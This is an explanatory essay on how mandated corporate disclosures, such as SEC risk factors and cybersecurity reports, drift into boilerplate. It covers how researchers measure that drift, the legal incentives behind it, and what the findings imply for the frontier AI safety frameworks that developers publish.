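# Why mandated corporate disclosures become boilerplate, and what that means for AI safety frameworks

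## Mandated disclosure and the meaning of boilerplate

Mandated disclosure is information that a law, rule or contract requires a company to publish or file. Much of it consists of figures, such as the interest rate on a loan or the profit in annual accounts, but some is mainly prose. Governments now require companies to describe the risks they face, what they do about forced labour among their suppliers, and how they guard against cyberattacks. Critics complain that these descriptions are, or become, boilerplate, meaning text so general or so widely shared that it tells the reader little about the particular company. Some developers of the most capable AI models now have to publish similar descriptions, and the same complaint may come to apply to those too.

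### Why governments choose disclosure

A government worried about forced labour in supply chains could ban the goods or order companies to inspect their suppliers. It could instead require companies only to report publicly on their conduct, hoping that investors, customers and campaigners will put pressure on them.

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), explains why legislators so often choose to mandate disclosure. Disclosure appeals to believers in free markets because it leaves prices, quality and entry to the market unregulated, and to believers in personal autonomy because people still make their own choices. It costs the government almost nothing, and the businesses that bear the cost rarely resist hard, since the alternative may be a harsher rule. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to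 state the terms of credit, by 92 votes to none. When a mandate fails, legislators seldom blame the method and tend to conclude that the disclosure needs more content.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider go further and argue that mandated disclosure is inherently bound to fail. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), a short version of their case, they write that disclosure "cannot be fixed". One reply in The Regulatory Review objects that they pass over many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Another, *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), accepts that disclosure fails but blames the lack of effective regulation behind it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence also comes mostly from borrowers, patients and shoppers, who face an unfamiliar decision once and have little time for it. Corporate risk reports have some professional readers, so the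 argument about overwhelmed readers probably applies less well to them than the argument about legislators and the companies that disclose.

Economists ask for a further justification, because a company that gains on balance from publishing something will publish it without an order. *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of research on corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting, describes several benefits that could still justify a mandate. One company's disclosure may help readers judge other companies, which the company has no reason to consider when deciding what to publish. A company's own promise to publish bad news along with good is hard to make credible, but a law with penalties can make it credible. Disclosure can also reduce harm to third parties, since a factory that must publish its pollution has a reason to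 cut it. For social and environmental reporting, Christensen and colleagues find the reduction of such harms, together with savings to the users of the information, more persuasive than the other arguments. All of these benefits require the published text to carry information, so a statement that every polluter could sign would not give a factory a reason to pollute less.

The legislator must also decide how precisely to word the requirement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a range from a general standard (tell patients what a reasonable patient would want to know) to a fixed script (the warning that American police read to suspects). A script takes great foresight to write. A general standard takes less, but it gives companies little guidance, and those that fear enforcement protect themselves by disclosing too broadly.

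### Three senses of boilerplate

People use the word boilerplate for at least three things, which often occur together but need not.

Shared text is wording that many companies have in common. Two airlines may describe the danger of rising fuel prices in the same sentences, and the description may be accurate for both. It tells the reader something about airlines but not how these two differ. Sharing is sometimes deliberate. A template is a fixed set of fields that every reporting company must fill in the same way. It standardises the questions so that readers can compare the answers.

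Repeated text is wording that a company carries over from one year's report to the next. It can be very specific to that company. If a company has an unusual arrangement for supervising its security staff and describes it in the same paragraph every year for five years, the paragraph still distinguishes that company from others and informs a new reader, but someone who read the earlier reports learns only that either the arrangement hasn't changed or nobody checked whether it had.

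The risk disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discourages companies from listing risks that "could apply generically to any registrant", meaning any company that files with the SEC. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*, by Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, gives a typical caption from company filings: "Climate change could adversely impact our business and results of operations." A brewery or a bank could use the same caption. The paper contrasts this with details that some companies add to the equally common warning about labour disputes, such as the percentage of employees under collective agreements and the dates those agreements expire. With those details, an investor can estimate when a strike might happen and how much of the workforce it might involve.

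Text can be generic without being repeated, because a drafter can write it afresh every year in words that no other company uses. A search for matching passages will miss such text, and it will also flag accurate, useful passages that happen to recur. This is one reason researchers use several measures. One of them is specificity, the share of a text that consists of concrete details such as names, dates, places and amounts. Specificity is still only a proxy for how informative a disclosure is. An informative disclosure changes what a reader can correctly infer or decide about the company, which a page full of names and dates may not do.

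Drift is a decline over time in how informative a disclosure is, so a disclosure that was generic in its first year has not drifted. Two companies' reports may look equally empty today even if only one company's disclosures have drifted, and only the early reports can show which. The remedy depends on whether drift occurred. If the text was once informative, a regulator can look for what changed, such as a court ruling or a habit of copying. If it was empty from the start, the wording of the requirement or the companies' reasons for secrecy are more likely causes, and an order to rewrite the text every year would probably produce new generic text.

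Drift can also happen without a company changing its wording. A sentence that distinguished a company one year stops doing so once its competitors adopt it, and a description of a security programme becomes less useful if it isn't updated as the programme changes.

### What theory predicts

Managers know more about their company than outsiders do. Investors who suspect that the other party to a trade is better informed will trade less or demand a discount, and managers may run the company for their own benefit if nobody can observe them. Theorists disagree about how much mandating disclosure helps. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen group the theories by two opposed predictions.

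Haapamäki and Sihvonen use the term "transparency channel" for the prediction that a credible mandated disclosure narrows the gap between what managers and outsiders know, which helps investors judge how well a company would withstand trouble. They trace the idea to work by Robert Verrecchia in 1983 and by Douglas Diamond and Verrecchia in 1991. Christensen and colleagues explain that the expected gains include shares that are easier to trade, cheaper capital for the company and closer monitoring of its managers.

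Through the compliance channel, companies instead produce standard text that satisfies the law and reveals little. Haapamäki and Sihvonen draw here on Ronald Dye (2001) and on Anne Beyer and colleagues (2010). Being specific is risky because competitors, trade unions, tax authorities and regulators can all use what a company publishes for investors, and an optimistic forecast may bring a lawsuit. Christensen and colleagues note that these risks arise mainly with detailed statements and matter little for broad or aggregated ones. A manager who must publish something therefore has a reason to keep it broad. The law can fairly easily require a paragraph on a subject, but requiring a revealing one is much harder because the regulator usually knows less about the company than the person who drafts the paragraph.

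Both forces can operate under the same rule, more strongly on some companies than on others. In practice, the predictions differ on whether the text varies with companies' actual circumstances and whether readers respond to it. But a lack of response can have another cause. Haapamäki and Sihvonen also discuss a confirmatory channel, from 1998 work by Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer, in which investors pay little attention to an annual report because they have already learned what matters from faster announcements. A flat share price on the day of publication fits the confirmatory and compliance channels equally well.

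### Four disclosure regimes

The longest record comes from the risk factors in SEC filings. *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, 2026) dates the practice to 1964 SEC guidance for sellers of speculative securities. The SEC turned the guidance into a rule for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to public companies' annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Item 1A of the annual report, Form 10-K, must discuss the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would attach importance to it. A 2020 amendment replaced "most significant" with "material" and required companies to group their risks under headings, place generic ones at the end, and add a summary of no more than two pages if the discussion exceeds 15 pages.

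Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies and partnerships, British or foreign, that supply goods or services, carry on at least part of their business in the UK and have an annual turnover of £36 million or more. According to the law firm Linklaters, each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it. The Act suggests topics, including policies, checks on suppliers, areas of risk and staff training, but requires none of them. The only sanction is a court injunction at the request of a government minister, and Linklaters knows of no case in which a minister has sought one. A bill the government introduced in June 2026 would make the topics compulsory and add fines of up to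 £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater.

The European Union, the United Kingdom and California have each adopted their own climate reporting mandates, so climate reporting has no single rule of this kind. In the United States, the SEC issued guidance in 2010 on climate matters that its existing disclosure rules might cover, and in March 2024 it adopted a dedicated rule for nearly all public companies. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists the required subjects: governance, strategy, risk management, targets, greenhouse gas emissions and certain effects of severe weather on the financial statements. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026), the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, stopped defending it in March 2025 and proposed to withdraw it in May 2026.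 The general disclosure rules still require American companies to report climate risks that are material to investors.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011 and 2018 and adopted a binding rule in July 2023. For financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023, companies must describe in Item 1C of their annual report, Form 10-K, how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, how the board oversees those risks, and what role and expertise managers have. This is a standing disclosure, which a company publishes whether or not it has had an incident. The rule also requires an event-triggered disclosure on Form 8-K when a company suffers a material incident.

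Haapamäki and Sihvonen show the difference with AT&T's filings. In the risk factors of its February 2024 report, AT&T warned that cyberattacks may have a material adverse effect on its operations. In Item 1C of the same report, it said that the board had delegated oversight to the audit committee and that a chief information security officer led the security staff. In its July 2024 8-K, it reported that intruders had copied customers' call and text records from a workspace on an outside cloud platform between 14 and 25 April.

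The American rules may soon change. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, the rulebook behind both Item 1A and Item 1C. The review was still under way in November 2026. The legal site Free Writings reported that five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April to rescind or narrow both parts of the cybersecurity rule. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, has suggested publishing the risks common to most companies once, in a separate document. Ormsbee and colleagues, whose firm represents investors in securities lawsuits, doubt that this would shorten the filings, because companies rely on long lists of risks to defend themselves in court.

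### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which further safeguards apply. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but laws and federal contracts now require some developers to publish them.

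Of the four regimes, Item 1C is the most similar to AI safety frameworks. Both are standing disclosures, mostly in prose, about internal processes that outsiders cannot observe, and the company chooses most of the words. Companies also have similar reasons to be vague in both, since precise details may help attackers, competitors or litigants. Unlike a list of risks, a framework contains commitments about future conduct, which could help readers because outsiders can sometimes compare those commitments with what the developer later does. That works only if the commitments are definite enough to break. A capability threshold worded so loosely that no test result could show a model had crossed it would be generic in the same way as the caption about climate change.

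## How boilerplate is measured

Thousands of American companies file a risk-factor section every year, many of them several thousand words long. Researchers can't read them all closely, so they use computers to count features of the text that should separate generic writing from informative writing. The main measures are how many concrete details a text contains, how much of its wording other companies commonly use, how closely it follows last year's version, and how much a summary can shorten it.

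### Four formulas

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity by running each company's risk-factor section through a named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names and quantities in text. The program picked out people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates.

specificity = number of named entities ÷ number of words

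The word count excludes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Research on climate reporting uses a related measure of vague commitments, the cheap talk index.

Standardised language is measured as the share of a text built from phrases that many companies use. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014) listed the four-word phrases that were extremely common in annual reports from a company's home country. They removed phrases that regulations probably required, then marked every sentence containing at least one phrase on the list.

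standardised share = words in marked sentences ÷ words in the whole text

The method works because two writers seldom use the same run of words by chance, even on the same subject.

The list of common phrases depends on which companies the researcher compares. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) counts a three-word phrase as common if it appears in 10% to 90% of the risk sections in the same industry. A sentence counts as standardised if it contains ten or more common phrases, or if they make up at least a tenth of its three-word phrases. With this list, the paper finds a link between standardised wording and the letters in which SEC staff question a company's risk factors. The link disappears when the list comes from all companies instead of industry peers.

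Researchers usually measure year-on-year similarity as cosine similarity. They count how often each word occurs in each year's text, then list the counts for the first year as *a* and those for the second as *b*.

similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The bottom line adjusts for length. Two texts score 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) instead measures repetition by counting the words in sentences that contain an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report, and calls such text sticky.

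Bloat, a newer measure from Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, is the proportion of a text's length that disappears when a language model summarises it.

bloat = (words in original − words in summary) ÷ words in original

The idea is that padding and repetition vanish in a summary, while separate facts take up room.

### A worked example

Suppose a drinks company has to describe its dependence on suppliers. It could write this:

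> We depend on a limited number of suppliers for certain materials. If any of these suppliers were unable to meet our requirements, or if prices increased, our business, financial condition and results of operations could be materially and adversely affected.

Or it could write this:

> In 2025 we bought 70% of our glass bottles from Harlow Glass, whose only furnace is in Leeds. Our contract ends on 30 June 2027. A furnace shutdown would halt our bottling and cost us about $2 million a month.

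Both paragraphs are invented and 40 words long. The generic one contains no named entities, and the specific one contains six: 2025, 70%, Harlow Glass, Leeds, 30 June 2027 and $2 million. Counting each name, date or amount as one item gives the specific paragraph a specificity of 0.15. Counting the ten words in those items separately would raise it to 0.25, so a study has to state which convention it follows. Removing stop words would also raise the score.

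To measure bloat, suppose a language model shortens the generic paragraph to ten words: "Problems with key suppliers or prices could harm our business." It shortens the specific one to 26 words: "Harlow Glass's only furnace, in Leeds, makes 70% of our bottles under a contract ending June 2027. A shutdown would cost about $2 million a month."

| | Generic paragraph | Specific paragraph |
|---|---|---|
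| Words | 40 | 40 |
| Named entities | 0 | 6 |
| Specificity | 0 ÷ 40 = 0 | 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15 |
| Words in summary | 10 | 26 |
| Bloat | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 | 14 ÷ 40 = 0.35 |

Calculating the standardised share requires a collection of other companies' reports. If "financial condition and results" were on the list of common phrases, the whole second sentence of the generic paragraph would count as standardised. That sentence has 29 of the paragraph's 40 words, so the share would be 72.5%.

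A year later the company updates the specific paragraph, changing only 2025 to 2026, 70% to 75% and $2 million to $3 million. In the first version "our" occurs three times, "in", "a", "glass" and "furnace" occur twice each, and 29 other words occur once each. The squares of those counts add up to 9 + 16 + 29 = 54. The second version also gives 54. Three words no longer have a match, so the numerator of the formula is 51.

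similarity = 51 ÷ (√54 × √54) = 51 ÷ 54 = 0.94

The paragraph scores 0.94, or almost unchanged, even though the company has updated its purchases and raised its estimate of the monthly loss by half. The score would be the same if the new estimate were $50 million.

### Does specificity track anything readers use?

These formulas are useful only if the scores are related to what readers can learn from a disclosure. Hope and colleagues ran the fullest test of specificity, using 14,865 annual reports, at most one per company per year. The reports were filed from 2006 to 2011, the first years in which the SEC required a risk-factor section. The average specificity was 0.054, or about five specific items per 100 words after removing stop words.

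The first measure was based on share prices over three days, from the day before a company filed its report to the day after. It was the difference between the company's actual return and the return estimated from general market movements. The sign of the difference was ignored because a detailed account of a risk may reassure investors or alarm them, and either response would suggest that they learned something from the text. The analysis controlled for many other influences, including the company's size and past volatility, the length and readability of the report, and the market's earlier reaction to the year's earnings.

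More specific risk sections were associated with larger price movements. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity, about 0.03, accompanied an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, around a fiftieth of the average movement of about 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher relative to its normal level, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. Quantities accounted for most of the result, especially sums of money and dates. The names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect as a group.

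Investors might be responding to some lasting difference between companies that write specifically and those that don't, rather than to the specific writing itself. To test this, Hope and colleagues compared each company's 2006 specificity score with investors' reactions to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory. They found no significant relationship, but the test used only 4,158 observations, and its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the main one. A further analysis, which related changes in a company's specificity to changes in the market's reaction, gives better support because it removes the effect of any fixed company trait.

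The result also varied with how much companies could lose by being specific. Companies that spent heavily on research and development, and so probably had more to hide from competitors, wrote less specific risk sections. When Hope and colleagues split the sample, greater specificity was associated with larger market reactions only among companies that reported no research spending. For share prices, though, the difference in this association between the two groups was not statistically significant.

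The second test concerned analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, which from 2007 required them to publish three valuations of each company for the coming year: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. The gap between bull and bear, divided by the base case, measures how uncertain the analyst is about the company's prospects. If analysts judge risk well, wider gaps should go with larger errors in the base case a year later.

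Hope and colleagues collected 627 sets of these valuations by hand, 260 for companies with the most specific fifth of disclosures and 367 for companies with the least specific fifth. In the most specific group, a range 10 percentage points wider was associated with an eventual error about 1.6 points larger. In the least specific group, the error was only 0.5 points larger, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Analysts also gave slightly narrower ranges for companies with more specific disclosures, by about 3 percentage points against an average of 63.

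I'd be cautious about a causal reading of that last test.

Companies that write specifically may be the ones whose risks are easiest to put into numbers, and analysts would then assess those risks better whatever the filing contained. The sample is also small and comes from one bank. Together, the two tests make it likely that specificity carries some information on average across thousands of filings, but the effects are too small for the score to be of much use in judging any single document.

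### Where the scores mislead

A company can raise its specificity score without giving investors any useful information. For example, it could write, "Northgate Drinks, which Jane Marsh and Tom Reid founded in Leeds in 1987, depends on a limited number of suppliers." That sentence has five named entities in 20 words, so its specificity is 0.25, which is higher than that of the paragraph about Harlow Glass. But an investor learns nothing from it about the supply of bottles.

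The same thing happens in real filings. Hope and colleagues reprint the 2007 risk section of Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle components, as an example of high specificity. Much of it is specific, such as the statement that the Volvo Group accounted for 17% of the year's sales. But the section also names the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and the agency that enforces it, which any American maker of vehicle components could do. Their example of low specificity, from the manufacturer Tennant, includes a statement that the company does not use derivatives to manage its exposure to the prices of steel, oil, gas and lead. That statement contains no named entity, yet it distinguishes Tennant from any competitor that does use them.

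Specificity is a ratio, so it can fall even as the amount of detail rises. In Hope and colleagues' sample, the average risk section grew from 4,193 words in 2006 to 6,051 in 2011, while average specificity slipped from 5.57% to 5.22%. The number of specific details rose, but the rest of the text grew faster. Whether readers were worse off depends on how hard the details had become to find, so a falling ratio alone doesn't establish drift toward boilerplate.

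Scores from different studies can rarely be compared directly. Dyer and colleagues report a median of about 51 specific terms per 1,000 words for whole annual reports. Hope and colleagues report an average close to 190 for the annual report outside the risk section. The two teams probably cleaned and counted the text differently, since differences in how companies write are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

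Repetition is even harder to interpret, because an honest company whose arrangement with Harlow Glass hasn't changed should publish nearly the same paragraph again. A high similarity score is suspicious only if the company's circumstances have changed, and the researcher has to establish that from another source. Small but important additions also barely change the score. A new 60-word warning, for example, makes up only 1% of a 6,000-word section.

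Wording shared between companies can help readers. Lang and Stice-Lawrence used cosine similarity to compare each company's report with those of its industry peers, and treated a high score as a sign of comparability. Among the more than 15,000 non-US companies they studied, those whose reports contained fewer stock phrases and used vocabulary closer to that of American peers tended to have shares that were easier to trade and more analysts following them. A company can therefore make its reports easier to compare by using the same terms as its competitors, without copying their sentences.

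Bloat scores can mislead for both short and long texts. A summary could hardly shorten the 12-word sentence "We have only one supplier of bottles and no contract with it." Its bloat is therefore close to zero, which seems right, but its specificity is also zero. A useless one-line disclosure could score equally well on bloat. A longer text may shrink a lot when summarized because it explains a technical matter that lay readers need explained. The score also depends on which model writes the summary and on its instructions, and the formula does not check whether the summary kept the important facts. For example, the 26-word summary of the Harlow Glass paragraph left out the warning that bottling would stop.

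The measures also disagree. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reports a correlation of only 0.22 between a lack of specificity and standardised wording, although earlier researchers had used each as a measure of boilerplate. A study may therefore find more boilerplate on one measure but little change on the other. Dyer and colleagues use several measures and acknowledge that none directly captures how useful the content is. Haapamäki and Sihvonen scored 3,440 Item 1C sections and argue that low specificity in them may be a deliberate security precaution.

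### What human graders add

A person who knows the business can ask whether a detail matters. Hope and colleagues describe an SEC reviewer who objected to a warning by Eagle Materials, a supplier of building materials, that economic conditions might reduce the value of its pension assets. He called the warning "too broad and generic" and wrote that he could not see why the risk would be unique to the company. Counting names cannot resolve his objection, because it doesn't measure how the warning relates to the business.

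Hope and colleagues also checked their formula against human graders. They gave accounting students 95 risk sections, 19 from each fifth of the specificity ranking, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Average ratings fell steadily from the most specific fifth to the least. Across the 94 responses, the correlation between the students' ratings and the formula's scores was 0.51, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

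Even that agreement may overstate how well the formula measures specificity. The instructions sensibly defined a specific disclosure as one containing information that could not apply to other firms. But the sample sentences began with one naming Google, Microsoft, their search products and a percentage of profit, and those with fewer such details were rated lower. The samples in effect taught the students to reward the same items that the program counted. A stricter check would have asked the students what they could now predict about the company, or whether they could tell it from a competitor with the names hidden.

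Human readers can also notice what a company has left out. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* examined 200 letters from SEC staff about risk factors. The staff asked the company to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in only seven. When judges found a company's warnings inadequate, the most common reason was that the company had omitted a material risk. Every formula above measures only the words a company printed, so a section that described minor risks in detail but left out a serious one could score well on all of them.

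Human judgement is less consistent, however. The same paper found that many judges assessed specificity largely ad hoc, without an objective benchmark. Graders can reduce the problem by answering fixed questions, working independently and reporting how often they agree. Grading 14,865 annual reports this way would take too long, but few AI developers publish safety frameworks, so people can read every one. Phrase counts are also less dependable with so few documents, because a phrase can look common when only two or three developers have used it.

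## Legal liability and the growth of SEC risk factors

When the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, its commissioners expected companies to write two or three pages about what worried their managers most, as Paul Atkins, a commissioner then and the SEC's chair now, recalls in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026). By 2024, S&P 500 companies were writing nearly 14 pages on average, according to figures from Deloitte and the University of Southern California in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). No SEC rule called for the extra length. The 1964 guidance behind the requirement asked for "short, concise paragraphs", as Corporate Compliance Insights notes, and the current rule discourages generic risks. The most likely explanation is how American law treats a company whose share price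 has fallen.

### The drafter's choice

A lawyer drafting risk factors for the drinks company that buys its bottles from Harlow Glass may wonder whether to include port strikes, which have never delayed the company's shipments. If she leaves them out and a strike later empties the warehouses, the share price may fall and investors may sue, arguing that the company disclosed other risks but omitted this one.

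In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over an omission alone under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's main ban on misleading statements. They must show that the omission made one of the company's statements misleading. But companies make many statements each year, and investors can argue that a list of risks is misleading if it leaves out an important one.

Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are in a way "like a free insurance policy". Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a port strike will lead to a lawsuit next year, and that the suit would cost the company $10 million. The expected cost is $5,000. If a paragraph warning of the risk would halve that, it is worth $2,500 to the company, and a lawyer can write it in an hour for perhaps $800. The same reasoning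 supports adding paragraphs on earthquakes, changes in tax law, and dozens of other risks. The lawyer's calculation leaves out the time investors need to read the additional pages.

A year later, the lawyer has even less reason to delete the paragraph, because keeping it has almost no downside. To test for this pattern, Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, estimated each year how likely each company was to face a securities lawsuit, then compared changes in that estimate with changes in the length of the company's risk factors. Companies wrote more when the likelihood rose but made no significant cuts when it fell.

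### A safe harbour for "meaningful" warnings

Long lists of warnings also help a company that publishes forecasts. Congress worried that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging managers from telling investors what they expected, so it created a safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. This provision shields a company from liability for a forecast if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany it and identify important factors that could make the results materially different.

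Suppose the drinks company forecasts sales growth of 10% and achieves 2%. Investors sue, and the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, pointing to its risk factors. If the judge finds the warnings meaningful, the claim about the forecast usually ends there, without any inquiry into what the managers knew. Otherwise the company may have to hand over internal documents, which is slow and expensive. Nelson and Pritchard explain that courts let a company refer, in a press release or investor call, to the risk factors in its SEC filings, so one section can protect a whole year's forecasts.

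Congress did not intend to protect generic text. The official report accompanying the Act said that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice" and that warnings must convey substantive information. Some judges have enforced this requirement. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to protect the company at an early stage of the case because its warnings might have stayed the same while its risks changed. Other courts have rejected warnings as too cursory or too cryptic for an ordinary investor.

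Even so, the safe harbour may reward general warnings, because lawyers write them before anyone knows what will go wrong and judges read them afterwards. A warning that Harlow Glass's only furnace might fail covers one event, while a warning about "disruptions in supply" also covers a dispute over prices or a flood at the factory that makes the caps. The broader warning tells investors less in advance, but it is more likely to match whatever eventually happens.

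Judges also lack an agreed way to decide whether a warning is meaningful. Cazier, McMullin and Treu read more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 for *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* In a suit against Motorola, the judge called the company's risk factors extensive and specific and noted that they ran to more than eight pages. In a suit against the data-storage company Fusion-io, the court approved warnings that were "virtually identical" to ones that an appeals court had already accepted. Judges' most common reason for accepting a company's warnings was that they covered risks that could change its results, and the usual reason for rejecting them was that a material risk was missing. Neither reason gives a lawyer cause to remove a superfluous warning.

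### What judges and SEC staff accept

Cazier and colleagues also tested statistically whether vaguer and longer warnings did better in court. They found 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge had ruled explicitly on a company's warnings, and matched them with 231 annual reports. They compared each report's length and specificity with those of the report from the most similar company in the same industry, and controlled for the company's size, riskiness and other traits.

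Judges were less likely to reject warnings that were longer or less specific. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for length lowered the estimated probability of rejection by 7.6%, and the same move toward vagueness lowered it by 13.7% (both probably percentage points, the usual unit for such estimates). The result for length weakened once the analysis controlled for the topics covered, which suggests that longer warnings did better partly because they covered more topics. Standardised wording had no significant link with judges' decisions.

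The result for specificity came mainly from names of people, organisations and places. Hope and colleagues, however, found that investors responded to amounts and dates but not measurably to names. If both results are right, a company could add the amounts and dates that investors use with little added legal risk, and the law would conflict less with informative disclosure than the overall result implies. But 144 lawsuits is a small sample for such a fine distinction.

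The sample is also limited to companies that investors had sued. Specific warnings might prevent some suits, and a study of court rulings would miss that benefit. Cazier and colleagues caution that judges may have been responding to some other quality of the text that accompanied vagueness.

SEC staff can send a comment letter, which asks a company to explain or improve a filing. For this second test, Cazier and colleagues used 33,725 annual observations of companies, of which 1,607 (4.8%) had drawn a letter about risk factors. Companies whose wording resembled that of their industry peers were less likely to receive one. The difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of similarity was small, at about 0.5%, which is roughly a tenth of the base rate if the figure is in percentage points. Length made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that staff who review one industry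 treat its usual wording as normal. Long, vague text therefore seems to help companies in court, while standard text helps slightly with the SEC.

### Before and after the mandate

Nelson and Pritchard found that, at least before 2005, companies at greater risk of being sued wrote better risk factors than other companies. We would expect the opposite if vague warnings work better in court. At the time, companies could choose whether to disclose risk factors in their annual reports, but the safe harbour already gave them a reason to warn investors.

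Nelson and Pritchard first estimated which companies investors were likely to sue, from traits such as size, share turnover and recent falls in the share price. The average estimated probability of a suit was 13.1% a year in the riskiest tenth of companies and 2.3% overall. They then drew a random sample of 181 companies that had been in the riskiest tenth at least once between 1996 and 2004, and another of 112 that had never been in the riskiest 40%. They followed both groups to 2010, five years into the mandate.

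In the high-risk group, the median length of the risk factors rose from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. In the low-risk group, it never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. It jumped when disclosure became mandatory, but usually remained less than half the high-risk median. During the voluntary years, high-risk companies also wrote more readable risk factors and changed them more from year to year.

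To measure repetition, Nelson and Pritchard divided the number of three-word phrases that appeared in both years' texts by the number that appeared in either. The median score was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. Texts from two different companies typically scored 0.01, so even the high-risk group reused most of its wording. After the mandate, the groups no longer differed significantly in repetition (excluding 2005, when low-risk companies had to write much new text) or in readability.

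The researchers then tested whether companies that wrote more about their risks had more volatile share prices over the following year. While disclosure was voluntary, this was true of high-risk companies, even after controlling for earlier volatility, but not of low-risk companies. Under the mandate, longer risk factors preceded greater volatility in both groups, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

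The convergence is therefore poor evidence of drift, since much of it came from improvement among companies that had previously said little. But low-risk companies quickly went back to repeating their text. The mandate made them write a substantial section but apparently didn't make them rethink it each year.

Differences in method can explain most of the apparent conflict with the court study. Nelson and Pritchard measured length, revision and readability, but not specificity. A company that fears lawsuits can revise its warnings every year, as *Asher* encourages, and still word each one broadly. The two studies also interpret length differently. Nelson and Pritchard treat it as a sign of thoroughness, while critics of risk factors consider much of the same text padding. Liability seems to make companies attend to their warnings, but gives them less reason to be precise.

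### Evidence of a decline

The first research on the mandatory section suggested that it was informative. Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008, using a list of more than 300 risk-related words. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they wrote about the kinds of risk they faced. Companies with heavy debts, for example, devoted more of the section to financial risk. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the amount of disclosure was associated with a 1.9% rise in share price volatility over the following year. After accounting for risks that investors could already see, it was also associated with a return 0.68 percentage points lower in the three days around the filing.

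The researchers concluded that the disclosures were not boilerplate, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the amount and subjects of the text varied with companies' risks. A heavily indebted company could fit that pattern by copying ten generic paragraphs about debt.

Two later studies are less favourable. Dyer and colleagues examined whole annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and found that the text became longer, more repetitive, more standardised and less specific. They sorted the text into 150 topics and found that risk factors, fair-value accounting and internal controls accounted for virtually all the growth in length. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) compared investors' reactions to risk factors before and after the financial crisis and, according to Cazier and colleagues, found that the market's response to unexpected disclosures had weakened in recent years.

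Campbell's and Beatty's teams both studied how investors respond to unexpected disclosures, so their findings probably differ because of the periods they covered. Campbell's data end in 2008, when the section was new and the crisis had made investors unusually alert to risk. Hope and colleagues found that more specific reports moved share prices more. That fits either finding, because they compared companies with one another, which doesn't show whether the average response was falling.

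A weaker market response could have other causes, such as faster news from other sources or calmer markets. But Dyer and colleagues measured the text itself, and their results point in the same direction. Together, the market and text evidence make it fairly likely that risk factors were somewhat informative at first and have since drifted toward boilerplate.

### Risks that had already occurred

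A generic warning can expose a company to liability if the event it describes has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had improperly obtained data about its users. Investors sued after the share price fell in 2018, arguing that the word "could" implied that no such thing had yet happened. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit allowed that part of the case to proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding the question.

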